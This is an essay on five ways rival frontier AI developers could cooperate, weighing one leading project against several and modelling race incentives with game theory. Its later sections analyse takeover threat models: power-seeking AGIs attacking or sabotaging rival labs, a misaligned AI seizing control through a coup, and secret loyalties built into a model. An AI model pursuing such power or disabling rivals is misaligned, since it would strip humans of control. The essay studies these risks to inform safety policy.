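# Five Ways Competing AI Developers Could Cooperate, Toward One Leading Project or Toward Safety Among Several

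## What the developers compete over and the five ways they could cooperate

Frontier developers are the companies and state projects that train AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. They compete for customers, investors, researchers and computing power, and some of the people who run them have worried for years about how this competition affects safety. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a report on a June 2019 workshop, Duettmann, Karp and colleagues quote Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the laboratory DeepMind (now part of Google), on the danger of developers cutting corners in a race to the finish. OpenAI expressed a similar worry in its Charter, a public statement of its principles, about the last stretch of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

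Cooperation could reduce some of the pressure. Developers could help whichever of them is ahead or merge their efforts, either of which leads toward a single leading project. They could also stay separate and share safety work, or agree to slow down. Whether there is one project or several, they could promise to share the gains.

### The developers at the end of 2026

Three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, compete at the frontier. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, adds xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia as American companies with their own models. China has more developers. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai tend to be the best known abroad, but Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek, SenseTime, StepFun, Baichuan and MiniMax also maintain model families, as do the electronics maker Xiaomi and the food-delivery company Meituan. None of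 these developers is a state project.

The Chinese developers are near the frontier but not at it. Artificial Analysis, which combines many tests into one index, scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 in November and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47. OpenAI, Google and Meta scored in between, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Computing power explains part of the gap. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

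Points on an index are hard to interpret, so people who argue about cooperation usually measure a lead by the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the American lead at about six and a half months, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts it at six to seven. The lead depends partly on how much followers can learn from the leader's work. The ChinaTalk article estimates that Chinese developers would trail by 13 to 14 months if they could not learn from American developers' released models, proven methods and leaks.

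Among the American companies, leads are much shorter. Fable 5.2 took first place on the Artificial Analysis index from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* describes this as the latest in a series of changes at the top. Fable 5.2 also set a record of 174 on the research group Epoch AI's index in early November, and OpenAI's best public model had matched that score by the 26th.

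### What first place brings

The developers compete most visibly for money. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post comparing the two companies, puts Anthropic's revenue at a rate of $81 billion a year and OpenAI's on course for about $70 billion, with each company worth around $1.2 trillion. Anthropic has committed to buying about $895 billion of computing power and OpenAI about $750 billion. Each commitment is more than ten times the company's yearly revenue, so neither company can easily afford to fall behind the other for a year.

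Each developer gains something different from being ahead, depending on its business. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 shortly before its stock market listing, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes the benchmark results as just what the company would have wanted then. OpenAI is preparing to list in 2027. Google has more ways to earn from a strong model. *AI in 2026* (Shivam, 2026) notes that Apple agreed in January to base its future models on Google's Gemini, and that Google now has nearly 100 outside customers for its AI chips. A good model quickly brings Chinese developers users, but much less money. Meituan entered the race in June 2026 and by the end of that month had a model in the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Yet China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and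 Anthropic do.

First place in any given month is a small advantage, though. Gemini 4 Carbon beat Fable 5.2 on a test of business workflows by 53.9% to 51.4% but lost on a coding test by 61.2% to 69.9%. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

The companies are also racing for a larger, more distant prize. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) lists both AGI and recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems, among their goals. A developer that reached RSI first might turn a lead of weeks into one that nobody could close. This is uncertain, but the possibility may make developers willing to risk more. Outsiders might also notice late, because public rankings cover only public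 models, and OpenAI already has an internal model that is ahead of anything it sells.

### One project or several

A unipolar outcome is a future in which one project, or the AI it controls, is so far ahead that no other project can restrain it. In a multipolar outcome, several projects of comparable power persist and can restrain one another. People disagree about which would be safer.

Barnett and Scher (2025) describe one unipolar path, the "US National Project", in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. The American government races to build advanced AI, draws in other developers, keeps the technology away from terrorists and rival states, and then uses its lead in AI to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Each step can fail. The government might lose its lead, provoke a war, or build a system it cannot control, or a few people inside it might use the system to seize power. Barnett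 and Scher, who work at a nonprofit that favours an international halt, consider the plan unacceptably dangerous.

A multipolar world is easier to imagine because it could develop from the present situation. The three American companies might keep overtaking one another every few weeks, with Chinese developers half a year behind and governments mostly not intervening. No developer would get far enough ahead to dictate terms. Barnett and Scher describe a similar scenario, "Light-Touch", but doubt it can last because they expect governments to step in once AI matters enough to armies and economies. If they are right, a world with several developers could still end up with only one.

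### Why developers hurry

Safety work takes time, and a developer that takes longer to release a model loses ground to its rivals. According to Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released 12 models between 7 October and 18 November 2026 and 44 over the year. At that rate, if one company held a model back for an extra month of testing, its three rivals would release about six in that time. Some of those would be small, cheap models that don't threaten a flagship, but customers and investors would notice the rest.

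If all four companies took the extra month, none would lose ground to the others, but each would still have a reason to skip it. This is a collective action problem, in which all would gain if all cooperated, but each has reason not to. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, takes the idea from a 2019 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues and applies it to today's laboratories. Defection means breaking or declining a cooperative arrangement while others keep to it, and here the defector gains a month on everyone. Even a company that intends to test may hurry because it expects the others to defect. Felstead acknowledges that safety can be in a company's commercial interest when customers demand it or when the company fears costly regulation. Whether rivals have reason to cooperate at all depends on how strong these opposing incentives are.

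The same difficulty appears between countries. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, puts that lead at six to nine months and concludes that "every month counts". Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and got no clear answer. Judging by American policy, Qian thinks the real answer is that more is always better, in which case no lead will ever be large enough for anyone to give up any of it for safety.

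### The five routes

The grouping in this table is new here. Nobody should cite it as an established list.

| What the developers do | Outcome it favours | What each gives up | Nearest real example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help the leader: those behind stop competing with a developer that is close to AGI and assist it | Unipolar | The helpers give up their own chance of being first; the leader gives up some secrecy | A promise in OpenAI's Charter |
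| Merge: several developers put staff, computing power and models under common control | Unipolar, if the merged project outruns the rest | Independence, and a separate claim on the profits | From outside AI: CERN, the European physics laboratory |
| Share safety work: developers test one another's models, report incidents and agree on standards | Multipolar | Some secrecy and staff time | OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's models in 2025 |
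| Slow down: developers limit how fast they raise capability, or halt work at a danger threshold | Multipolar | Time and revenue; the leader may also lose part of its lead | Calls in 2026 to "pace the frontier", without a formal agreement as of August |
| Share the gains: the most successful developer gives rivals or the public part of what it earns or builds | Either | Part of the winner's profit, or its exclusive hold on the technology | Chinese developers' free release of their models |

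The last column is weak overall, but weaker for some routes than for others. Sharing safety work is the only route that frontier developers have clearly taken. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran internal tests on the other's models, although only on models that were already public. Six large companies also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit through which they exchange some safety information.

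The only example of helping the leader is a written commitment, the stop-and-assist clause in OpenAI's Charter. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a rival that is close to advanced AI and to help it instead. Felstead points out that OpenAI has not defined which rivals would qualify or what counts as close.

There is even less evidence of a joint project, meaning one development effort under common control. Apple's deal with Google is not a step toward one, because Google is only supplying models and Apple keeps its own devices and cloud.

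Slowing down covers two arrangements. A pacing agreement limits how fast developers raise capability but need not stop them. In a coordinated pause, developers halt specified work by agreement once a model crosses a stated danger threshold. Some of what a pacing agreement would need now exists. In early December 2026, thezvi reported in *AI #197* that OpenAI had published a measure of its models' progress over time and suggested it as an aid to pacing. OpenAI had also agreed to some form of embedded evaluators, independent assessors with continuing, employee-like access inside a developer.

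Benefit sharing is any arrangement that passes on part of what the most successful developer earns or builds. The example of it here needs the most caution. Most Chinese companies let anyone download their best models and build on them for free. This spreads the technology, but the companies ask for nothing in return, so it gives rivals no reason to hold back.

### How others have divided the subject

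*Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) looks for "global" solutions, which keep every AI on Earth from being dangerous, not just one. It sorts them by how many AIs come to exist. Under "no AI", the world bans the technology or otherwise prevents it. Under "one AI", the first superintelligent system stops anyone from building another. Under "net of AIs", many systems balance one another and police any that go rogue. Under "humans inside AI", people become part of the systems.

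Turchin and colleagues classify the routes by the number of AIs, while the table is organised by the number of developers. These numbers can differ because, as they note, many teams might cooperate on a single AI, and one team might start many. They also put some of the five routes in unexpected categories. They put slowing AI development under "no AI", and spreading safety methods to every developer under "one AI", reasoning that whoever builds the first dominant system will then have the methods to hand. Their second choice is reasonable, since shared safety work makes a world of several developers less dangerous but does nothing to keep several of them in the race. "Favours" therefore has only a weak sense in that row of the table.

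Felstead's list is closer to what companies do from week to week. He tabulates seven forms of collaboration between laboratories:

- testing one another's models
- sharing reports of incidents
- exchanging safety methods
- pooling computing power for safety work
- building models together for use in safety tests
- pausing development when a model breaches a threshold
- setting standards

Six of Felstead's seven forms of cooperation involve sharing safety work, and the seventh, a pause, involves slowing down. Even the joint models are tools for testing, not a merged frontier effort. He emphasizes safety work because he is asking what competition law should permit for the sake of safety. His list is the better guide for a company that wants to start cooperating immediately, but it leaves out arrangements in which a company gives up winning or shares what it wins.

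An older, shorter list from the 2019 workshop consists of partnerships between laboratories, consortia of industry and universities, and communities of experts. It sorts cooperation by who takes part, and any of the five routes could begin in any of these groups.

### Combining routes, and who stands behind them

Developers can combine these routes. OpenAI's Charter promises that the company would both stop competing with a leading project and start helping it. A coordinated pause needs tests that all sides trust, so it depends on shared safety work. A developer that steps aside for a rival will probably want a share of the proceeds. Turchin and colleagues observe that a project years ahead of its competitors has a "safety time gap", extra time to work on safety before anyone catches up, so helping the leader could make a slowdown possible. Other pairs of routes conflict. If developers share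 capable models freely, followers catch up sooner and the leader has less time for safety work.

Each route could also rest on a private agreement, a government or a treaty. Companies could form a joint project by contract. A government could gather them into one, as in the US National Project. Several countries could found one together, which Turchin and colleagues call an "AI CERN". They imagine it building a limited AI to prevent dangerous ones. The engineers' daily work might be similar in all three settings, but the settings differ in who can join and who can punish a defector.

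They also differ in legal risk. Felstead, drawing on a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, describes four versions of the coordinated pause. Developers might pause on their own under public pressure, sign a contract to pause, submit to the same outside auditor and stop when the auditor reports a failed test, or pause because the law requires it. Under American competition law, a truly voluntary pause raises little concern and a legally required one raises none, but a contract among rivals to hold back their products carries considerable risk. A government could lower that risk with a safe harbour, a legal rule that protects specified conduct from liability.

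A treaty could reach developers in every country that signs. Turchin and colleagues sketch an agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would set safety rules, inspect its members and, in exchange, give them access to one another's results. They also think the agency would need the power to use force against those who refuse, and that governments would grant that power only after a spectacular accident.

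## Choosing between one leading project and several

Developers who want to cooperate should first decide whether they are working toward one leading project or toward safety among several. A company that pursues all five ways of cooperating at once could spend years strengthening a leader that it later wants to restrain.

Turchin and colleagues point out that the number of projects need not match the number of powerful AI systems. Developers can choose how many projects there are, but the number of systems that end up with power also depends on the technology.

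### The case for one project

Forethought is a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine what would change if all western AGI development merged into one project. They lean against the idea but take the arguments for it seriously.

The main attraction of merging is that the companies would stop racing one another. Hadshar and Davidson think this gain is real but smaller than it looks. Teams inside one project can race too, and governments could regulate the race between separate companies instead. Competition also sometimes improves safety, because companies look for faults in one another's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible.

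A single project might also be easier to guard. Only one security operation would have to protect the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system), and it would probably have government help. But the project would also be a more tempting target, so hostile states might attack it earlier and harder. Inspectors would have only one set of models to examine, but they would lose the help of engineers at rival projects who know enough to notice malpractice.

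The most important safety argument for a single project is that pooling the West's computing power might lengthen the American lead over China, giving the project time to pause between human-level and superintelligent AI, when Hadshar and Davidson think safety work is especially valuable. The longer lead only helps if the project does pause, and if politicians had set it up to beat China, they would find a pause hard to defend. China might also respond by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal the weights, or blockading Taiwan to slow the Americans down. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that a single project would make the race between the two countries worse.

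Others are more favourable to a single project. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is the usual source for the view that one well-aligned system, meaning one whose goals fit humanity's, is easier to make safe than many interacting systems. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) cite him for this view in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, then argue against it. Forethought has also looked at a project shared between governments, in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026). In a Forethought note that includes a draft treaty for such a project, the author tentatively finds the project feasible and desirable, but describes the note as unfinished.

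### The case for several

Trivedi and colleagues think Bostrom's comparison is unfair because it sets a single system that is already well aligned against a group of systems that nobody understands. In practice, nobody would know in advance that the single system was well aligned. If its goals were subtly wrong, or if the world changed in ways its training hadn't covered, there would be no other system to catch the mistake. Trivedi and colleagues point to the internet, immune systems and ecosystems as distributed systems that survive the loss of parts. The ecosystem example is less comforting than it sounds, since an ecosystem can recover from a shock while losing any particular species.

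Trivedi and colleagues' main argument is about how developers train AI. Most training treats the world as fixed, because the system learns from past data and developers score it on tests that don't react to it. Once the system is in use, people, institutions and other AI systems change their behaviour in response. If a pricing program exploits a pattern in the market, for example, everyone else has a reason to break that pattern. The harder the system exploits what it learned, the faster its knowledge goes out of date. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that a superintelligence built this way is unlikely to be cooperative, by which they mean able to take part in the process through which a society settles on good arrangements over bad ones.

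This is a reason to doubt that one brilliant optimiser could run the world well, but a weaker reason to want several projects, because three companies could each train a system in the same flawed way. Trivedi and colleagues also deny that competition produces cooperation by itself, citing experiments in which AI pricing agents came to charge more than competitive prices.

Having several projects also gives people more than one attempt at alignment. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, argues that alignment researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed to align GPT-4 without seeing it or its predecessors. Researchers learned by trial and error on earlier systems. In a world of many AIs, a flawed one need not be the last, because better ones can replace it. That holds only if people survive the flawed one, which depends on whether the other AIs can contain it.

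Millidge also warns that an AI that spends part of its resources on human welfare may later lose ground to one that spends everything on growth. Even if every system started out aligned, years of competition could favour the ones that cared least about people. Several projects would therefore still need to get alignment right, and may have to keep it right for longer.

### If one AI system in ten were aligned

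The most explicit argument that several systems are safer comes from a draft paper by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein on what they call the polarity problem, which is how likely a single AI is to end up in control. In their example, each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one of them defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a friendly ruler. If a large population of them survives, about 10% of it will be on humanity's side. They prefer the large population because the friendly minority could speak up for people, and people could join coalitions, as small countries do.

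Whether they are right depends on how many friendly systems people need. The table gives the chance of a safe outcome under three requirements, assuming each system's chance of being friendly is independent of the others'. The 70% rows are for comparison.

| Chance that any one system is aligned | What people need in order to be safe | One system | Three systems | Ten systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
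| 10% | At least one aligned | 10% | 27% | 65% |
| 10% | More than half aligned | 10% | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| 10% | All aligned | 10% | 0.1% | Almost zero |
| 70% | At least one aligned | 70% | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| 70% | More than half aligned | 70% | 78% | 85% |
| 70% | All aligned | 70% | 34% | 3% |

If a single aligned system is enough to protect people, adding systems always helps. If people need a majority, adding systems helps when each has a 70% chance of being aligned but hurts badly when each has a 10% chance. If one hostile system can destroy everyone, adding systems hurts in both cases. So the thought experiment favours several systems only if a small aligned minority is enough, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein don't show that it is. But they say that humanity needs a "critical mass" of aligned systems, and that long wars between AIs could kill people as bystanders.

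A minority of aligned systems might not be enough to protect people. Small countries can offer a coalition votes, territory or goods, but it is unclear what people could offer a group of superintelligences. Aligned systems might also be slightly less capable, because their developers had to build them under extra constraints. A coalition also has to keep its promises, and later in the same paper, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that AGIs will fight instead of bargaining because they can't trust one another to honour a deal. If so, a coalition that protects people would have to consist of systems that already share the same goals. People could not easily bargain for their own safety either. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that failures of information and commitment are especially likely between AIs and humans.

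The independence assumption is doubtful too. Developers hire from one another, train similar kinds of model on similar data, and copy whatever works. If all their systems were aligned or misaligned together, ten would be no safer than one, and every entry in a row of the table would equal its first. The truth is probably somewhere between full independence and this extreme. Sharing safety methods raises each system's chance of being aligned, but a hidden flaw in a method that everyone uses would make all the systems fail together. Having several developers protects people only if they check their systems in different ways.

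### How a lead could turn into control

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also built a model of when one AI would defeat the rest. In its simplest form there are two AGIs, both of which seek power. The leader appears first and tries to disable the laggard permanently, while the laggard tries to finish a defence in time. The model has four durations:

- takeoff time (TT), from an AGI's creation until it acts on its own and is able to plan an attack or a defence
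- attack time (AT), the time it then needs to prepare and carry out an attack
- defence time (DT), the time it then needs to prepare and put in place a defence
- lag time (LT), how much later the laggard starts its takeoff

The leader can attack once its takeoff time and attack time have passed (TT + AT). Counting from the leader's creation, the laggard can have a defence in place after the lag time, takeoff time and defence time (LT + TT + DT). The leader therefore wins if AT < DT + LT. Takeoff time cancels out, so in this model a fast takeoff doesn't by itself produce a single winner. If the laggard attacks while the leader only defends, the lag delays the attack, and the laggard wins if AT + LT < DT.

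The months below are invented to show how the two conditions work.

| Attack time | Defence time | Lag | Would the leader's attack succeed? | Would the laggard's attack succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 3 | Yes: 6 < 11 | No: 9 > 8 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | No: 6 > 5 | No: 7 > 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | Yes: 6 < 7 | No: 9 > 4 |
| 6 | 8 | 1 | Yes: 6 < 9 | Yes: 7 < 8 |

In the top row, counting from the end of the leader's takeoff, the leader attacks in month 6. The laggard finishes its takeoff in month 3 and needs eight more months for its defence, which is ready in month 11, five months too late. With a defence time of four months and a lag of one month, the laggard is ready in month 5 and both systems survive.

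Two more months of lag reverse that result, as the third row shows. Rivals that help the leader by handing over staff and computing power lengthen the lag, and they may do so before anyone knows whether the leader's AI is safe. The bottom row shows that a close race isn't always stable either. When defence is slow, a leader that only defends can lose to the laggard, so it has a reason to strike first.

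The model turns a person's beliefs into a probability, but choosing the numbers is hard because there is little evidence for any particular set of beliefs. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, someone who expects a lag of months but attacks and defences that take only days should put the chance of a single winner at 92% or more. In another, the average lag is 15 units of time, an attack takes 30 and a defence takes 3, and the chance is about 0.3%.

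Computer security offers some evidence about whether attack or defence has the advantage. If an attacker and a defender can each find only one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different ones, and the attack will succeed. With enough resources, the defender can find and fix nearly all the flaws, and the advantage may move to defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cautiously expect defence to take longer than attack. Millidge thinks the balance in computer security generally favours defence, although he suspects that a superintelligence would be very good at attacking.

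In more complicated versions of the model, the AGIs can choose whether to attack, and they nearly always do unless they would lose a lot by failing. An AGI that doesn't know whether it is ahead is more cautious, because a hidden rival might strike while it prepares an attack. Additional rivals also make an AGI more cautious, since it must beat all of them to gain sole control. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore recommend increasing what an attacker loses if it fails, improving defences and limiting the resources available to every AGI project. They are less sure about encouraging more projects, which would shorten the lags but also make it harder for humanity to refuse to build such systems, or to detect and disable them.

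Among other simplifications, the model treats the contest as a single encounter in which timing alone decides who wins, so relative strength plays no part. Bostrom gives an example in which relative strength matters. Each project needs nine months to reach the point where its AI drives most of its own improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would then reach strong superintelligence three months before its rival reached the nine-month point. The gap in capability would be enormous, although the lag would still be six months.

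### Whether one winner is likely

Millidge thinks a single winner is less likely than many people assume, mainly because the leader would need to improve itself several times before anyone caught up. He estimates that training a new model takes three to six months. American developers overtake one another within weeks, so at that pace a leader among them would not finish even one round of improvement before a rival caught up. It might finish one or two before Chinese developers, who are about half a year behind, caught up.

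Each round may also bring less than the one before. Millidge points out that developers have had to keep multiplying their training resources to get steady gains. New chips and power plants take months or years to build, even if a very capable AI orders them. He admits that an AI might instead learn continuously, as people do, or improve the software around it without retraining. Either would shorten the cycle and greatly weaken his argument.

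Even an AI with a large lead in intelligence would have to turn that lead into power over its rivals quickly. Millidge considers sabotaging rival laboratories' computers the fastest method. Winning elections or buying up the market would probably take too long. The leader could also come to dominate more slowly, by growing a little faster than everyone else, but he expects the others to form a coalition against it first, as players do in strategy games when one of them pulls ahead. That assumes AIs can make and keep alliances, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt. Millidge concludes that the evidence leans weakly toward several AIs, and that confidence about it would be "foolhardy".

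He also notes that defences against takeover by a hostile AI would stop a friendly one from removing hostile rivals. Anyone who thinks a single winner would be a disaster has a reason to keep racing even with no hope of winning, because staying close behind leaves the leader no time to take control. A company that reasons this way will not step aside for the leader, even if both sincerely care about safety.

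### Who would control a single project

A single project would be dangerous even if its AI did exactly what its owners wanted, because so much would depend on the owners. This is the main reason Hadshar and Davidson conclude that merging western development is "probably net bad", though they call the judgement very uncertain.

They expect a single leading project to concentrate power in several ways. Without rivals, it would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would get weaker AI. It would probably also work more closely with the government than any of several companies could, which would leave fewer independent centres of power. And fewer outside experts would be able to discover a secret loyalty built into the AI, which would make it serve one person while appearing to serve everybody.

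*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson et al., 2025) warns that a small group could use AI to seize power. Today such a group would need the cooperation of soldiers and officials, but it would need much less of it if AI systems could do those jobs. One commenter on the report adds that the group would have to trust its AI to carry out the takeover, which would make it easy for a misaligned AI to take power for itself. If so, a single project with weak oversight increases the risk of takeover both by a small group and by a misaligned AI.

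Supporters of a single project can reply that its founders could design it with safeguards, and Hadshar and Davidson consider several. Many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. The project's charter could forbid political lobbying and require openness about what its AI can do. Ownership and voting rules could spread control further. Hadshar and Davidson object that these are all policies that a sufficiently powerful project could abandon. A company with competitors, by contrast, has to keep selling good products or lose its customers.

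How much a leading project's governance matters depends on how powerful the project becomes. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that, after a large enough burst of AI progress, the first project to build AGI would become the world's government in practice, without anyone having chosen it. It also considers a future in which competitors soon catch up. A badly governed project would do limited harm in that case, but otherwise its founding rules could become the world's constitution.

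This objection is stronger than the 10% argument because it doesn't depend on a friendly minority of AIs winning a struggle. It also gives developers a reason to put off merging. Separate companies can merge later if the danger of racing becomes extreme, but a project that has absorbed all its rivals would be hard to break up. Hadshar and Davidson recommend work that would help with either one project or several, and better designs for both, rather than a push toward a merger now.

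### Questions that should tip the choice

- How long is the lead? A lead of many months gives one project time for safety work, if its leaders will use it. A lead of weeks gives almost none, so the other developers would have to create one by stepping aside or merging, and would bear the risk of having chosen the wrong leader.
- How easy is defence? If other systems can contain a dangerous one, several projects can tolerate some failures. If one dangerous system could do irreparable damage, each additional project adds risk, and there is more to be said for a single project or a strict common limit.
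- How confident is anyone that the AI will be aligned? If confidence is low, neither one project nor several is safe, and slowing down is more urgent than choosing between them. If it is high, the danger moves from the AI to the people who control it, which favours several projects.
- Would outsiders accept the leader's authority, and could they remove it? A project whose leaders answer to courts, legislatures and other countries has a better claim to sole control than one that answers to its founders. If nobody outside could stop the leader from breaking its promises, rivals should not help it get further ahead.

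## Working out whether rivals have reason to cooperate

An agreement between rivals lasts only while each expects to do better by keeping it than by breaking it. Anyone arranging one should work out what each developer could gain and lose before choosing how to encourage cooperation, because a method that works in one race can be useless in another. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a simple way to do this.

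### Four payoffs and one condition

Suppose two developers are each preparing a new model, and each can either test it carefully (cooperate) or release it in a hurry (defect). Each developer then has four possible payoffs:

- R, if both are careful
- S, if it is careful and its rival hurries
- T, if it hurries and its rival is careful
- P, if both hurry

A payoff covers everything the developer cares about, including revenue, reputation and avoiding a disaster. It leaves out harm to others that the developer neither pays for nor minds. So the developers share an interest in caution only if R is greater than P for them. If outsiders would bear nearly all the damage from hasty releases, both companies might be content to hurry, and an agreement between them couldn't fix that until a court or regulator made them pay for the damage.

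If R is greater than P, the decision depends on what each developer expects of the other. Let p be the chance, in one developer's eyes, that its rival will be careful. Caution is then the better choice when

pR + (1 − p)S > pT + (1 − p)P

The left side is the average payoff from being careful, and the right side is the average payoff from hurrying.

If R = 4, S = 1, T = 5 and P = 2, in invented units, then being careful is worth 1 + 3p and hurrying is worth 2 + 3p, so hurrying is better by 1 whatever p is. Even a developer that was certain of its rival's good faith would hurry. Both end up with 2, when they could have had 4 by both being careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and pledges and friendly meetings won't solve it, because they only affect p.

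If T falls to 3, perhaps through a promise to share profits, hurrying is worth 2 + p, so caution is better once p exceeds one half. Each developer would then prefer to be careful if the other is, and the remaining obstacle is their lack of confidence in each other. An inspection that raised p could be enough to make them cooperate.

### Five factors that favour cooperation

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) names five factors that make cooperation more likely. Each corresponds to one term of the condition. The table starts from the example with T = 3 and changes one number at a time.

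| Factor | Change | How it might come about | Caution pays once p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises | An inspector confirms that the rival runs its tests | 1/2, as before |
| Shared upside | R rises from 4 to 5 | Customers pay more when the whole industry is reliable | 1/3 |
| Low exposure | S rises from 1 to 1.5 | A careful developer keeps its customers even when it releases late | 1/3 |
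| Low advantage | T falls from 3 to 2 | Careful rivals can soon catch up with a hasty release | 1/3 |
| Shared downside | P falls from 2 to 1.5 | A disaster would bring lawsuits against both | 1/3 |

Most real measures change several terms at once. A fine of 1 for skipping tests lowers both T and P, and in this example it would make caution the better choice at any p above zero. In the prisoner's dilemma, any fine above 1 would do so whatever the rival did. Askell and her co-authors use similar reasoning to explain why drug companies, which also profit from being early, don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Regulation, liability and customers make an unsafe drug expensive for the company that sells it.

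Trust and payoffs also affect each other. If a developer can see that its rival would gain little by cheating, it has more reason to trust the rival, and showing that trust can encourage the rival to trust it in return. Distrust can spread in the same way. Askell and colleagues therefore recommend correcting false beliefs about how much the companies' interests conflict, along with joint research, more outside oversight and stronger rewards for meeting safety standards.

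Leads among American developers are only weeks long, which probably makes cooperation less likely. When a rival is close behind, a little haste can decide who is first, so T is high and each developer has reason to expect the other to hurry. Beliefs about danger matter too. A company that thinks its rivals exaggerate the risks will put T and P higher than they do. Predicting what that company will do requires using its own estimates, even if they are wrong.

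### When the same rivals meet again

Developers release models again and again, so one that hurries this time can suffer for it next time. Suppose each developer is careful for as long as the other has been, and hurries forever after a single breach. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. Being careful forever is worth R/(1 − δ). Hurrying once and then suffering mutual haste forever is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Caution is at least as good when

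δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the prisoner's dilemma numbers, the right side is (5 − 4)/(5 − 2), or one third. Two developers that would certainly hurry in a single round can cooperate in a long series if the next round matters to them at least a third as much as this one. Models come out every few weeks, so impatience alone would rarely push δ below one third.

A decisive final win undermines this in two ways. First, δ also has to include the chance that there will be a next round. If a developer thinks there is an 80% chance that the present round will settle the race for good, its δ can't exceed 0.2, and the threat of future punishment is too weak. Second, the prize makes T, the payoff from hurrying alone, much larger. If T were 50 instead of 5, δ would have to be at least 46/48, or about 0.96. Both changes would come as developers got close to AGI, so an agreement could work well for years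 and then fail when people most needed it.

Cooperation is even harder to sustain if both developers know which round will be the last. Nobody could punish a breach in that round, so both would hurry. Knowing this, they would have no reason to be careful in the round before, and so on back to the first.

Askell and colleagues doubt that the race must end. Companies may keep competing to stay ahead indefinitely, in which case the threat of punishment would still deter them from breaking agreements. Askell and colleagues also warn against punishing too readily, because a developer might break an agreement by mistake or a rival might misread its actions. Some forgiveness stops one such error from ending cooperation.

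### How careful the winner would be

So far we have treated each developer as either careful or hasty. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead lets each team choose how careful to be, in a race that does end in a decisive win.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, capability matters more to winning than lowering safety does.

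Armstrong and his co-authors then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. They do this for teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | Nobody's capability known | Only own known | Everyone's known |
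|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk, and so does a technology that rewards skill over haste. More teams usually raise the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At e = 0.5 and µ = 4, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

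Knowledge of capabilities is dangerous because a team that learns it is weak has a reason to cut corners. When everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity (e), up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2 and has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. If enmity fell to 0.5, the same leader would choose 0.4. Today's developers are fairly close to knowing each other's capabilities because public rankings show roughly where everyone stands, although companies also have unreleased models.

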